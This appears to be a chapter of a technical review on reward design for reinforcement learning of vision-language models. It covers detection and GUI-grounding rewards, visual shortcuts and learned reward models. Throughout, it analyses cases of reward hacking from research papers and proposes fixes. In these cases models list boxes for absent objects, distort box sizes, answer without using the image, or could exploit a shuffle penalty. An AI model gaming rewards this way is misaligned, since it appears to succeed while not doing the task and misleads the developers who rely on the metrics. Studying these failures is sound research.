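Average precision (AP) can also be the reward. For one category, the program sorts the predicted boxes from most to least confident and marks each as right or wrong at some IoU threshold. As it goes down the list, it tracks precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. AP is the average precision across all levels of recall. Suppose there are two bicycles and three predicted boxes, which are right, wrong and right, in that order. Precision is 1 when the first bicycle is found and 2/3 when the second is, so AP is about 0.83.

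If the wrong box had come last, AP would have been 1, because the list would already have reached full recall. VLMs do not usually output confidence scores, so Shen and colleagues assigned every box a confidence of 1. COCO's software then keeps the tied boxes in the order the model listed them. A model that lists its most reliable boxes first can therefore add doubtful ones at the end without lowering AP.

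AP50 uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO's mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over categories and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

### How a detector learned to list everything

Shen and colleagues found a larger loophole when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter VLM, to detect objects from written descriptions. Each training prompt named objects in the image and added one to three descriptions borrowed from other images. The model was supposed to draw boxes around the objects in the image and ignore the borrowed descriptions.

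COCO's software computed the reward for each image. It leaves out any category that has no ground-truth object in that image, so the policy could box an absent object, such as a "white swan in the water" on a photograph of a tennis court, without losing any reward. Boxing everything named in the prompt also ensured that the policy never skipped an object that was present.

Two tests exposed this problem. The first used a filtered version of COCO that leaves out categories with more than ten boxes, and every prompt named all 80 categories. The metric was computed over the whole dataset, where every category has true objects somewhere, so the false boxes now counted against the model. The second test, OVDEval, uses harder descriptions and deliberately includes misleading ones.

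| Reward used in training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| AP50 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with a penalty for surplus boxes | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training with either of the plain rewards made the model worse. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 18.5 on COCO and 26.5 on OVDEval, so whether reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised fine-tuning depended on the reward.

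The difference between AP50 and mAP is too small to interpret. *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* calls AP consistently better than AP50, but bases this on one comparison, 27.4 against 27.1.

The penalty multiplies the mAP by a factor that depends on the number of boxes:

R = min(1, true boxes / predicted boxes) × mAP

Suppose an image contains two of the named objects, and the policy boxes both perfectly but adds three boxes for absent categories. The plain mAP is still 1.0 because the software skips absent categories. The penalty factor is 2/5, which lowers the reward to 0.4.

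Response length was also a sign of surplus boxes. With the AP50 reward, responses grew during training, most of all when the researchers removed the KL penalty. They stayed short with the penalty for surplus boxes. *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* reports that in a separate run with the plain mAP reward, the average response grew from 140 tokens to 241, excluding those of 3,000 tokens or more. The number of these very long responses rose from 281 to 534. The post suggests surplus boxes as a possible cause.

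Shen and colleagues warn that the penalty can reduce recall by making the model cautious. In their results, recall still rose by 10.1 points in the 3-billion-parameter model, 7.8 in the 7-billion one and 1.1 in the 32-billion one, though precision rose more, by between 11 and 20 points. The models trained on the plain rewards had lower recall than the penalised one, despite their longer lists. Duplicate boxes may explain this, since they find no new objects and the researchers' example of a hacked response contains many of them.

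The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Om AI Lab, the group behind the project, reports a rise from 11.4 to 18.8 on COCO in its own account. The paper is also inconsistent about the penalised model's precision, which is 57.6 in the text but 67.3 in the table.

With the penalty, the model began to list which objects were present before drawing any boxes. On the tennis photograph, it listed swans, apples and yoga poses as absent in its reasoning, then boxed only the racket and the player. Shen and colleagues call this an "aha moment", although the new reward directly favours checking which objects are present.

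The penalised reward still leaves some wrong boxes unpenalised, because the factor depends only on the number of boxes. Suppose an image contains two objects of different categories and the policy has found one, giving an mAP of 0.5. Adding a second box for a category absent from the image leaves the factor at 2/2, so the reward doesn't change. A third box raises the reward to 0.67 if it finds the missing object and lowers it to 0.33 if it doesn't, so adding it increases the expected reward only if the chance of success is above 50%.

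The problem did not arise in the group's simpler task, in which the model draws one box for one description. The reward was plain IoU, and listing more boxes would not increase it. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a benchmark unlike the training data from 56.5% to 63.1%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 54.8%.

### Box size on screens

Even when a model predicts a single box, the reward can distort the box's size. In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM to draw a box around the screen item that matches an instruction. They compared a hit reward, which is 1 if the centre of the predicted box falls inside the true one, with IoU, which measures how much the two boxes overlap. With the hit reward, accuracy rose, but the boxes shrank and IoU fell later in training. With the IoU reward, IoU rose, but the boxes grew and accuracy fell.

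The hit reward does not depend on box size, so it does not stop boxes from shrinking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that smaller boxes more often land on the core of the target. IoU probably encourages larger boxes because it penalizes a box that is too small more than one that is too large by the same number of pixels. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the prediction has the same centre, a 60-by-60 box has an IoU of 0.36, while a 140-by-140 box has an IoU of 0.51. When the size is uncertain, a policy should therefore earn more reward by erring on the large side.

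The researchers call both trends reward hacking. That label seems right for the IoU reward, since the agent's job is to click the correct item. Shrinking boxes do no harm if the agent only clicks the centre, but they would matter to a user who wanted the item outlined. The only evidence is training curves from runs on 900 examples.

Adding the hit and IoU rewards did not reliably help, because one of them could still dominate. Zhou and colleagues added a third term, which compares the four edges of the predicted box with those of the true box. The term is the harmonic mean of 1 − e over the four edges, where e is an edge's error as a fraction of the image's width or height. With weights of 1 for the hit, 0.25 for IoU and 0.125 for the edges, both accuracy and IoU improved, and the predicted box sizes moved closer to the true ones.

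When trained with the edge term alone, the model did not even learn the output format. The researchers suspect that the term rewards bad boxes too much. On a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel screenshot, a box with every edge off by 100 pixels would still score 0.9, even if the target were a 30-pixel icon that the box missed completely.

Their final model reached 90.3% on ScreenSpot, a benchmark for locating items on a screen, after training on about 17,000 examples. The final training setup also dropped written reasoning and changed the GRPO objective, so the score does not isolate the effect of the reward.

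Another solution, used in *AdaZoom-GUI* and *GUI-C$^2$*, is to have the model output both a click point and a box. The click reward scores the point and the IoU reward scores the box, so one set of coordinates no longer has to satisfy both rewards.

### Do smooth rewards train better models?

The hit reward drops from 1 to 0 at the edge of the target. *UI-AGILE* (2025) objects that it scores a click on the very edge of a button as highly as one in the centre, and proposes a reward that falls with distance from the centre. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G$^2$*, went further and gave partial credit outside the target as well. They observed that people's clicks cluster around the centre of a target in roughly a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, pattern, and used the same shape for the reward:

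R = exp(−½ × (dx²/σx² + dy²/σy²))

Here dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the centres of the predicted and true boxes, and σx and σy are half the target's width and height. For a button 80 pixels wide and 40 high, this term is 1 if the predicted centre is at the button's centre, 0.61 if it is at the midpoint of the right edge, and 0.14 if it is 40 pixels to the right of that midpoint. The total reward adds a second term, called coverage, which treats the predicted box as a Gaussian too and measures how much the two Gaussians overlap.

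Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM with several rewards and tested it on ScreenSpot-v2:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Hit | 87.4 |
| IoU above 0.5 | 85.8 |
| Hit and IoU above 0.5 | 86.5 |
| Gaussian, paid only inside the target | 88.4 |
| Gaussian with the same width for all targets | 87.8 |
| Gaussian, full version | 93.3 |

On ten difficult examples, the average distance from the target fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels with the Gaussian reward, but swung between 200 and 400 pixels with the all-or-nothing rewards. Adding a reward for correctly formatted coordinates made no meaningful difference to accuracy (93.2%). Making the model write out its reasoning first, and rewarding it for following that format, reduced accuracy to 88.7%.

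The gap of 5.9 points may overstate the benefit of smoothness. The same paper lists the untrained model at 88.8% on this benchmark, above all three all-or-nothing results. Training with a reward for hitting targets left the model less accurate at hitting them, which suggests that something else went wrong in those runs.

Tang and colleagues attribute the gain to useful feedback at any distance, but this explanation is also open to doubt. For the 80-pixel button, a prediction 200 pixels to the side gets about 0.000004 from the first term. GRPO could magnify such tiny differences, but many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which would suppress them. The coverage term gives more at that distance, about 0.04, but removing it reduced accuracy only to 92.1%, so the credit for near misses probably matters more than feedback from far away.

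Coverage may also bring back the incentive to draw large boxes. In the same example, a policy that is 200 pixels off can raise its coverage reward from 0.04 to 0.23 by doubling the width and height of its box. Larger boxes would not affect scores on a benchmark that tests only the centre, but they could matter in tasks that use the whole box.

*MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of GUI agents, states that dense rewards performed about as well as the hit rule, so the developers kept the simple rule. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

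*Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) tests a different improvement, a reward based on what the click does. A labelled box can fail to match the area where a click has the intended effect. For example, clicking the words beside a checkbox may tick it even though the click is outside the labelled box. The researchers trained on 1,745 items from Gitea, a web application for hosting code, and tested on 1,841 items with page layouts that the model had not seen.

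Rewarding the outcome was not consistently better than the box rule. Effects of up to 1.42 points in single runs reversed when the researchers repeated training with other random seeds. They conclude that errors in the boxes acted as noise that averaged out, much like the random verifier errors in the decimal experiment.

Judging by the size of these reversals, a difference of about a point between two rewards, each tested in one run, could easily be chance. Chance could easily explain the 1.2 points that coverage added, but not the whole gap between the Gaussian and hit rewards. It could also easily explain most of the differences in *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs*, where five detection rewards scored between 27.1 and 29.3.

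### Where rules are worth writing

Rules take almost no compute to run, and a fault can be simple to fix once someone has found it. For example, the penalty that nearly doubled VLM-R1's score on COCO is a single extra factor in the reward. Fixing a comparable fault in a learned reward model would usually require collecting new judgements and retraining the model.

Finding the fault requires a test that does not share it. *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* describes an evaluation mode in which the prompt names only the categories present in the image. A model that boxes everything it is asked about would look fine in that mode. The researchers saw the problem because they also tested with all 80 categories.

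Obtaining the reference answers takes the most work. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, 2026) trained a detector on 22 million examples, then used GRPO with geometric rewards to correct unwanted behaviors from that first stage and make the coordinates more precise. Even the small training runs on screenshots relied on boxes that others had already drawn. UlrickBL avoided some of this work by generating synthetic images to train a model that draws boxes around building windows, but a harder set still needed annotation by hand.

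Rule-based rewards work much better for counts, bounding boxes and transcribed totals than for open-ended descriptions, which have no single correct wording. An edit-distance reward would give many good descriptions a low score, and a keyword-matching reward would accept a bare list of nouns.

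## Can a model earn the reward without looking at the image?

A policy can learn visual shortcuts, which are ways to reach the rewarded answer from the question's wording or general knowledge without using the image. This can happen because a reward for correct answers reinforces a lucky guess as much as a careful count.

A reward for correct answers encourages the model to look at the image only to the extent that looking improves accuracy on the training questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. On a set of chart questions, half the rollouts read the chart and are right 60% of the time, while the other half guess from the text and are right 45% of the time. The average reward is 0.525, so reading the chart earns 0.075 more than average and guessing earns 0.075 less. If the guesses were also right 60% of the time, the reward would favour neither. If they were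 right 70% of the time, perhaps because the questions state most of the numbers, training would move the policy towards guessing. Training is therefore more likely to encourage guessing when the model often misreads images or when the answers are easy to predict without them.

### Tests with blank images

The simplest test for shortcuts is to remove the image after training and see how far accuracy falls. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on illustrated mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. They did this once with GRPO and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They then tested both models on six benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, and averaged the accuracy:

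| Training | Original image | Black or white image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

Before training, the model had scored 43.0 with the images. On MathVista, one of the six benchmarks, blank images even raised the DAPO model's accuracy from 61.9 to 65.4. Gao and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the answer produced "blind reasoners".

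The results show that a model can score high on these benchmarks with little use of the image. They are weaker evidence that training taught the models to ignore it, because the comparison includes no blank-image score for the untrained model. In a separate test, hiding random patches of the image reduced the untrained model's accuracy from 42.9 to 27.5, a much larger drop than blank images caused after training. But a partly hidden diagram may mislead a model more than a blank image does.

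The sample responses suggest several reasons why a model can answer correctly without the image. One question asks which statement about making ammonia is incorrect, and textbook chemistry is enough to answer it. In a geometry problem, the model without an image calculated an angle of 75° but chose 105°, the correct option. In a bar chart question, the model given a blank image listed the same four items and sales figures that it had read from the real chart.

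The model is very unlikely to have invented those eight correct sales figures, though Gao and colleagues call them a hallucination. It may have memorised the chart from earlier training data, or the figures may have entered the responses when the researchers used another language model to shorten them for publication. A blank-image score counts lucky guesses, memorised answers and answers to questions that never needed the image, so it does not measure how often a model ignores an image that it needs.

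### Does long reasoning drift away from the image?

A model may also use the image at first but rely on it less as its reasoning continues. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three VLMs trained to reason. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at commas, full stops and line breaks, and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, levelled off and then began to fall. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak.

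The researchers also had GPT-5 classify the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1. GPT-5 attributed 55% of them to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic. Many of the misreadings were recoverable, meaning that they disappeared when Vision-R1 had to answer earlier. But this standard is generous, because the model only had to give the right answer at one or more of the earlier stopping points. A model that switches between the two answers to a yes-or-no question will almost certainly meet it.

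Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to "visual forgetting". When a VLM generates a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token, including the image tokens. The share of attention on the image tokens fell sharply as the reasoning grew longer. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) reports the same pattern.

Part of this fall in attention to the image occurs simply because the text gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly, 1,000 image tokens would get 91% of it after 100 tokens of text and 50% after 1,000. Tian and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment that inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning. Accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning, so the models had evidently been missing something in the image, though not much.

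Reinforcement learning can also increase attention to the image. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that reasoning tokens attended more to the image afterwards. The increase appeared under several training recipes, but only in the later layers. Even with this increase, a model can still attend to the image less at the end of a response than at the start.

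### Penalising answers that ignore the input

One way to discourage shortcuts is to alter the image during training and check whether the output changes. Gao and colleagues compared the policy's token probabilities for the original image, a copy with random patches masked, and a copy with added noise. Besides the reward for correct answers, their training objective includes terms that encourage the probabilities to differ between the original and masked images and to stay similar between the original and noisy ones. Another term penalises uncertainty, because the policy could otherwise keep its outputs similar under noise by spreading its probability evenly over many tokens.

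With GRPO, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 65.2% on the six benchmarks and from 70.4% to 76.4% on four medical ones. The blank-image results cover only the models trained without the new terms, so it is unclear whether the policy relied more on the image. The masking term could also mislead training, because it favours a different output even when the hidden patches contain nothing relevant and the right output is unchanged.

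Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, studied a simpler penalty in much more detail. The model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and the task was to answer questions about videos. Xu shuffled the frames of each video, asked the question again and compared the two answers. The reward was:

R = 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × format − strength × h

Here h is 1 if the original answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling, and 0 otherwise. The other two terms are also 1 or 0.

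To track the shortcut during training, Xu tested saved versions of the model on 640 separate questions with five options each. The questions ask about the order of actions or events, so shuffling the frames should often change the answer. Without a penalty, the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling was between 0.75 and 0.78 for about the first 16 training steps, then rose to about 0.91 by step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

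Before this rise, the model already gave the same answer to three quarters of the questions when the frames were shuffled, although Xu describes it as sensitive to the shuffling at that stage. Training strengthened a tendency that was mostly there at the start. An unchanged answer also doesn't mean that the model ignored the video, because the shuffled version still shows every frame.

The penalty reduced the share of unchanged answers, and accuracy fell with it. These are the levels at which each run settled, with the last column obtained by subtraction:

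| Penalty strength | Unchanged answers | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Xu points out that accuracy fell by 0.27, less than the 0.43 drop in the share of unchanged answers. One interpretation is that the shortcut had inflated accuracy, and the penalty removed that inflation while leaving the answers that depend on the video.

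The reward formula suggests another explanation. At strength 2, a correct, well-formatted answer that stays correct when the frames are shuffled earns 1 − 2 = −1, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. At strength 1, the correct answer earns 0, which is still less than the wrong answer's 0.1. The reward therefore favours wrong answers on any question that does not depend on frame order.

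GRPO magnifies this effect. If three of four rollouts answer such a question correctly, each correct rollout gets an advantage of about −0.58 and the wrong one gets about +1.73. These advantages are the same at both strengths because of GRPO's rescaling.

Many of the test questions are probably of this kind. The unpenalised model answered 78% of them correctly both before and after shuffling, whereas random guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time. Either the individual frames or the wording must have been enough for most of these answers. The penalty treats reliance on the frames the same as reliance on the wording, although using the frames is not a harmful shortcut.

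The last two columns of the table fit this explanation. Between strengths 0 and 2, the share of answers that were correct and stayed the same after shuffling fell by 0.40. The share that were correct but changed with the frame order rose by only 0.13, and the share that were wrong rose by 0.27. If the training questions gave the same results, the average reward at strength 2 would be about −0.17, less than the 0.1 that a policy would earn by answering every question wrongly in the right format. This does not prove that the penalty caused all the lost accuracy, since some of it may have come from guesses based on the text. A test with blank frames would help separate the two.

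A penalty below 0.9 would always leave a correct answer worth more than a wrong one, but Xu tested only strengths of 0, 1 and 2. A policy could avoid even this weaker penalty without using frame order to answer questions. It could answer from the text, learn to recognise shuffled videos by their jerky motion, and give a different answer whenever it saw one.

Xu also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters by training saved versions of the unpenalised model for 50 more steps each, with a penalty of strength 1. When the penalty began before the rise, the share of unchanged answers fell to 0.60. When it began during the rise, the share ended between about 0.74 and 0.78, and when it began afterwards, the share stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that an early penalty works much better than a late one.

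Another of Xu's runs complicates this conclusion. It had a penalty of strength 1 from the first step, yet its share of unchanged answers still rose to about 0.89 before settling at 0.67. So an early penalty did not reliably prevent the shortcut, and a late one might need more than 50 steps. Xu ran each penalised setting only once. Xu presents the work as a case study of one model, one penalty and one way of altering videos, and does not expect the exact numbers to hold for other models, penalties or alterations.

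### Rewarding accurate perception

Instead of penalising shortcuts, designers can reward the policy for extracting the right information from the image. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, do this in two passes:

1. The policy sees the image and the question. It writes a description of the image, then its reasoning, then an answer. A correct answer earns the usual reward.
2. The same policy gets the question and its own description, but not the image. If it now answers correctly, the description earns a reward of 1.

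The training software calculates separate advantages for the two passes and gives them equal weight. In the bicycle example, "a street with some parked bicycles" would fail in the second pass, and "three bicycles, one partly behind a van" would succeed. In one comparison, the extra pass lengthened training from about 10.5 hours to 13.

The researchers compared this with a reward for the answer alone, using the same 47,000 examples. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 47.1% to 48.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 50.7% to 52.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model. It rose from 46.0% to 49.5% for MiMo-VL-7B, which is from a different model family.

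The description reward's effect on shortcuts is less clear. Li and colleagues define the language shortcut rate as the share of all questions that the model answers correctly even though its description is not sufficient. They tested sufficiency by having Gemini 2.5 Flash try to answer from the description. With the description reward, the reported average rate fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the smaller Qwen model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the larger one. But the simple mean of the larger model's seven listed results is 8.7% with or without the reward. Its rate fell from 9.1% to 6.8% on HallusionBench but rose from 10.8% to 13.4% on RealWorldQA. The description reward seems to improve accuracy a little without consistently reducing shortcuts.

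The policy can exploit the reward because a description can be sufficient without being true. If the policy guesses that there are three bicycles and writes "The image shows three bicycles", it earns both rewards when the guess is right. A description that only states the answer also passes, as would an empty description on a question that needs no image.

Rewards for answering separate questions about the image are harder to earn in this way. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) introduces PEARL, which turns each training question into a checklist of smaller questions about the visual evidence, with answers that a program can check. If the main question is whether four people can each take a bicycle, the checklist might ask how many bicycles there are and whether one has a missing wheel. The policy answers the checklist in additional rollouts.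 Its score is both a reward and a gate on the reward for reasoning, so a correct conclusion earns less if the policy cannot read the evidence for it. The paper reports strong results on several multimodal reasoning benchmarks.

However, the checklist rollouts are separate from the rollouts that answer the main question, so a policy could use the image for the checklist and still guess the main answer. It could also guess the checklist answers if most photographs of bicycles show two intact wheels. As with other gates, the reasoning reward has little effect on images where the policy always fails the checklist.

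Tian and colleagues' method, VAPO, tests perception during the reasoning. For each training image, GPT-5 writes an equal number of true and false claims without seeing the question. The training software cuts a rollout's reasoning at 20 random points, adds a claim at each and checks whether the policy judges it correctly. Later judgments count for more, up to about 4.5 times as much at the end of the reasoning as at the beginning. The software multiplies the weighted score by 0.1 and adds it to the reward only if the final answer is correct, because without this condition the policy could raise its score by hardly reasoning at all.

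That condition only partly solves the problem. When every rollout in a group is correct and well formatted, their rewards differ only in the perception score, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the small weight on that score. Training would then favour shorter reasoning if it made the claims easier to judge. The policy could also learn to judge the claims it is given while using the image no more than before in its own reasoning.

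VAPO's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. The models differ in more than the reward. A cleaner comparison varied only the number of claims, starting from zero (ordinary GRPO). Average accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off at about 20 claims.

If annotators have marked the relevant object, a program can check perception directly. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) rewards the model for drawing accurate boxes during its reasoning. This reward improved average accuracy on all six benchmarks, slightly for counting and more for spatial questions. A similar reward for points produced no clear gain, possibly because a point doesn't indicate an object's size. The model could still draw the correct box and answer without using what is inside it.

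### Does the reasoning support the answer?

A policy can describe the image correctly and then give an answer that doesn't follow from the description. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) observed this kind of mismatch in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, where they trained Granite Vision 3.3, a 2-billion-parameter VLM, on illustrated physics problems. When they rewarded format and accuracy on open-ended questions, the model's reasoning increasingly failed to support its answers.

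They compared this with a rubric that gave half the weight to the answer and divided the rest among the physical principle, the unit, the reasoning and the format. A judge model scored everything except the format. Under the rubric, the reasoning score rose steadily during training. But the same judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

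Accuracy doesn't show which reward was better. In the best runs, the model answered 2.7% of the open-ended problems correctly with the simpler reward and 1.8% with the rubric. Over the five best runs, its accuracy averaged 2.3% with either reward.

When a task requires the model to act, the result of the action provides another check. *Bridging Physical Reasoning and Task Generalization via Visual Action Outcome Reasoning Alignment* uses two rewards for interactive physics tasks. One scores whether the reasoning matches the visible scene, regardless of the action chosen, and the other scores whether it matches what visibly happens after the action. If the model writes that a ball will roll left and the ball rolls right, the second reward can penalise the reasoning even when the action succeeds by luck.

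Rewards for agreement share a weakness when the same policy writes both the reasoning and the answer, because it can choose an answer first and then write a justification that fits. For the bicycle question, "I see one bicycle by the door and two by the wall, so there are three" is consistent even if the policy invented every detail. A consistency check therefore needs a separate check against the image. The visible result of an action is harder to fake, although vague reasoning such as "the ball will move" would agree with almost any result.

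### Rewarding attention to the image

A reward can also use the model's attention weights, without needing annotated boxes or written claims. Lilienthal and colleagues measured the final layer's attention to the image and rewarded the policy when that attention fell on pixels other than white or nearly white ones. Physics diagrams often have white backgrounds, so this reward favours attention to the drawing.

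On multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, accuracy was 50% with the attention reward and 27% with a format reward, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But accuracy was lower with the attention reward in thermodynamics and in waves and acoustics, where solutions depend more on formulas. The researchers suggest that attention to the image may compete with symbolic reasoning in such a small model.

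These results come from the best single run with each reward. The averages over the five best runs, shown in brackets, are quite different:

| Reward | All questions (%) | Thermodynamics (%) | Waves and acoustics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 30.4 (28.1) | 25.5 (33.1) | 27.3 (12.2) |
| Attention | 35.2 (28.9) | 13.9 (23.5) | 16.4 (29.3) |
| Format and accuracy | 46.0 (39.0) | 38.2 (39.5) | 61.8 (55.4) |
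| Format, accuracy and attention | 46.2 (42.6) | 41.2 (37.6) | 46.1 (41.5) |

On average, the attention reward still did worse than the format reward in thermodynamics, but it did much better in waves and acoustics. The standard deviation there was 22 points, so neither result is reliable. The trade-off between spatial and symbolic reasoning is therefore still a hypothesis. Adding the attention reward to the accuracy reward raised the overall average by 3.6 points, but that average remained slightly below supervised fine-tuning's 43.3%.

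*Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reached a different conclusion about using an attention reward alone. Its attention reward worked about as well without an accuracy reward as with one, while the accuracy reward alone brought only marginal gains. The paper argues that existing models can often reason well once they have found the relevant evidence. This may explain the difference, because a model that already reasons well gains more from looking in the right place than Granite, whose accuracy was only 21.7% before training.

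The two papers also define the reward differently. Lilienthal and colleagues' version treats the relevant part of a diagram the same as any other dark part, and in a photograph that fills the frame, nearly every pixel counts as foreground. *Look Again, Think Slowly* rewards a third property, attention that stays high late in the response, in addition to accuracy and format. Under any of these rewards, a policy could learn to attend to the image without using its content. A designer can test for this by changing the object that determines the answer and checking whether the model's answer changes correctly.

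## How are learned reward models built, and how do they fail in training?

Rules work poorly for open-ended descriptions. Someone who asks what is happening in a street photograph might prefer one description because it is clearer, includes what matters or identifies a sign as unreadable. Such qualities are hard to detect with a program, but most people can choose the better of two descriptions, and a learned reward model is trained on those choices.

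### From preferences to scores

Developers usually start with a VLM that can already answer questions about images. They replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every token, with a reward head, a small network that outputs one number. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, use the standard loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

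loss = −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

r₊ is the score of the preferred response, and r₋ is the score of the other. σ converts the gap between them into the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. Suppose the model scores "three bicycles, one partly behind a van" at 2.0 and "a street with some parked bicycles" at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model gives the first description a 0.82 probability of being preferred. The loss is 0.20 if a person preferred the first description and 1.70 if they preferred the second, in which case training narrows or reverses the gap.

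The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself and cannot serve as a pass mark. The loss also assumes that one response in each pair is better, so the Skywork team left out pairs of nearly equal quality.

The reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict people's choices. Suppose people preferred the longer response in 70% of the pairs, perhaps because longer descriptions usually contained more correct detail. A reward model whose only input was length would minimise its loss by scoring the longer response 0.85 higher, since σ(0.85) is 0.70. During reinforcement learning, a policy could then gain 0.85 by padding its descriptions.

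### Scoring heads, critiques and judges

A scoring head takes the prompt and one response and immediately outputs a score. This takes little compute but doesn't explain the score. Some developers have the model write a critique of the response first, and the head then scores the critique. This makes the score easier to understand, but a poor critique makes it inaccurate.

Developers can use a general VLM as a judge by prompting it to write its verdict as text, such as "1" or "2" for the better of two responses, so the model needs no reward head. They can also train it on preference pairs, with or without written reasoning before the verdict, to make it a generative reward model.

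*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these designs using the same 200,000 preference pairs and the same 7-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each design picked the preferred response. Random choice would score 50%.

| Design | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 64.5 | 75.6 |
| Critique, then score | 63.9 | 62.8 |
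| Prompted judge, no further training | 64.4 | 53.1 |
| Judge trained to write only a verdict | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Judge trained on examples of reasoning | 72.5 | 64.1 |
| Judge trained to reason by reinforcement learning | 82.2 | 71.4 |

The scoring head trailed the judge trained by reinforcement learning on Multimodal RewardBench mostly because of two categories. It chose correctly in 42.9% of the pairs about safety and bias and 49.3% of those about code, while the judge reached 99.6% and 79.6%. In general conversation on VL-RewardBench, the head did better, with 79.8% to the judge's 64.8%. The researchers suspect that the head lacked training data on safety and code, and that the judge could use the VLM's existing knowledge of both.

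The final model uses the scoring head, mainly because it requires less computation. For eight rollouts, the head produces eight scores, while a judge that compares every pair in both orders makes 56 comparisons and may write a page of reasoning for each.

### BaseReward's recipe

The final model, BaseReward, adds a two-layer reward head to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and was trained with the loss above on 2.8 million preference pairs. A SiLU activation between the two layers lets the head compute more than a weighted sum of features.

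The two-layer head scored 76.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 71.2% for a single layer. Heads with three, four and five layers scored 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%. Accuracy falls and then rises again as layers are added beyond two, so part of the two-layer head's lead may be chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two common additions to the training. One penalizes scores far from zero, and the other divides each score by the logarithm of the response's length to counter a preference for long answers. The penalty lowered accuracy and the length correction did not raise it, so they used neither. However, they measured accuracy on fixed pairs, and a length correction might still help in reinforcement learning, where the policy can lengthen its responses to raise its score.

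The choice of data made a larger difference. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each of more than ten datasets, including these:

| Training data | Pairs | Average on multimodal benchmarks | Accuracy on hallucination pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward mixture, with images | 200,000 | 74.0 | 78.4 |
| Ultra-Hard, text only | 63,000 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| Olmo-2, text only | 378,000 | 69.8 | 57.6 |
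| RLAIF-V, with images | 83,000 | 65.1 | 92.4 |
| MMPR, with images | 2,000,000 | 64.0 | 95.5 |

A model trained on 63,000 text-only pairs did better on average than one trained on 2 million pairs with images. The researchers credit the large amount of safety and mathematics material in the text data. Another likely reason is that a grader can judge many test pairs from the text alone, for example by spotting an arithmetic mistake. The last column supports this, because the models trained only on text were far worse at deciding which of two responses contains a hallucination, a task that usually requires comparing the responses with the image. Running the test without images would show how much of the average depends on them.

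Model size mattered less. The multimodal average was 77.9 with 3 billion parameters, 80.2 with 7 billion and 81.1 with 32 billion. Adding image data did not help the models grade text-only responses, and language models without vision graded them better, so the researchers recommend a separate reward model for text.

BaseReward scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench and 91.8% on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, the best published results for a single model on both. The second score is probably inflated, because BaseReward's training data includes the MM-RLHF preference pairs, which closely resemble that benchmark. On Multimodal RewardBench it scored 72.8%, well below the 82.2% of the judge trained by reinforcement learning. It was right on only 50.3% of the pairs about code, so even after training on 2.8 million pairs, it graded code from images barely better than chance.

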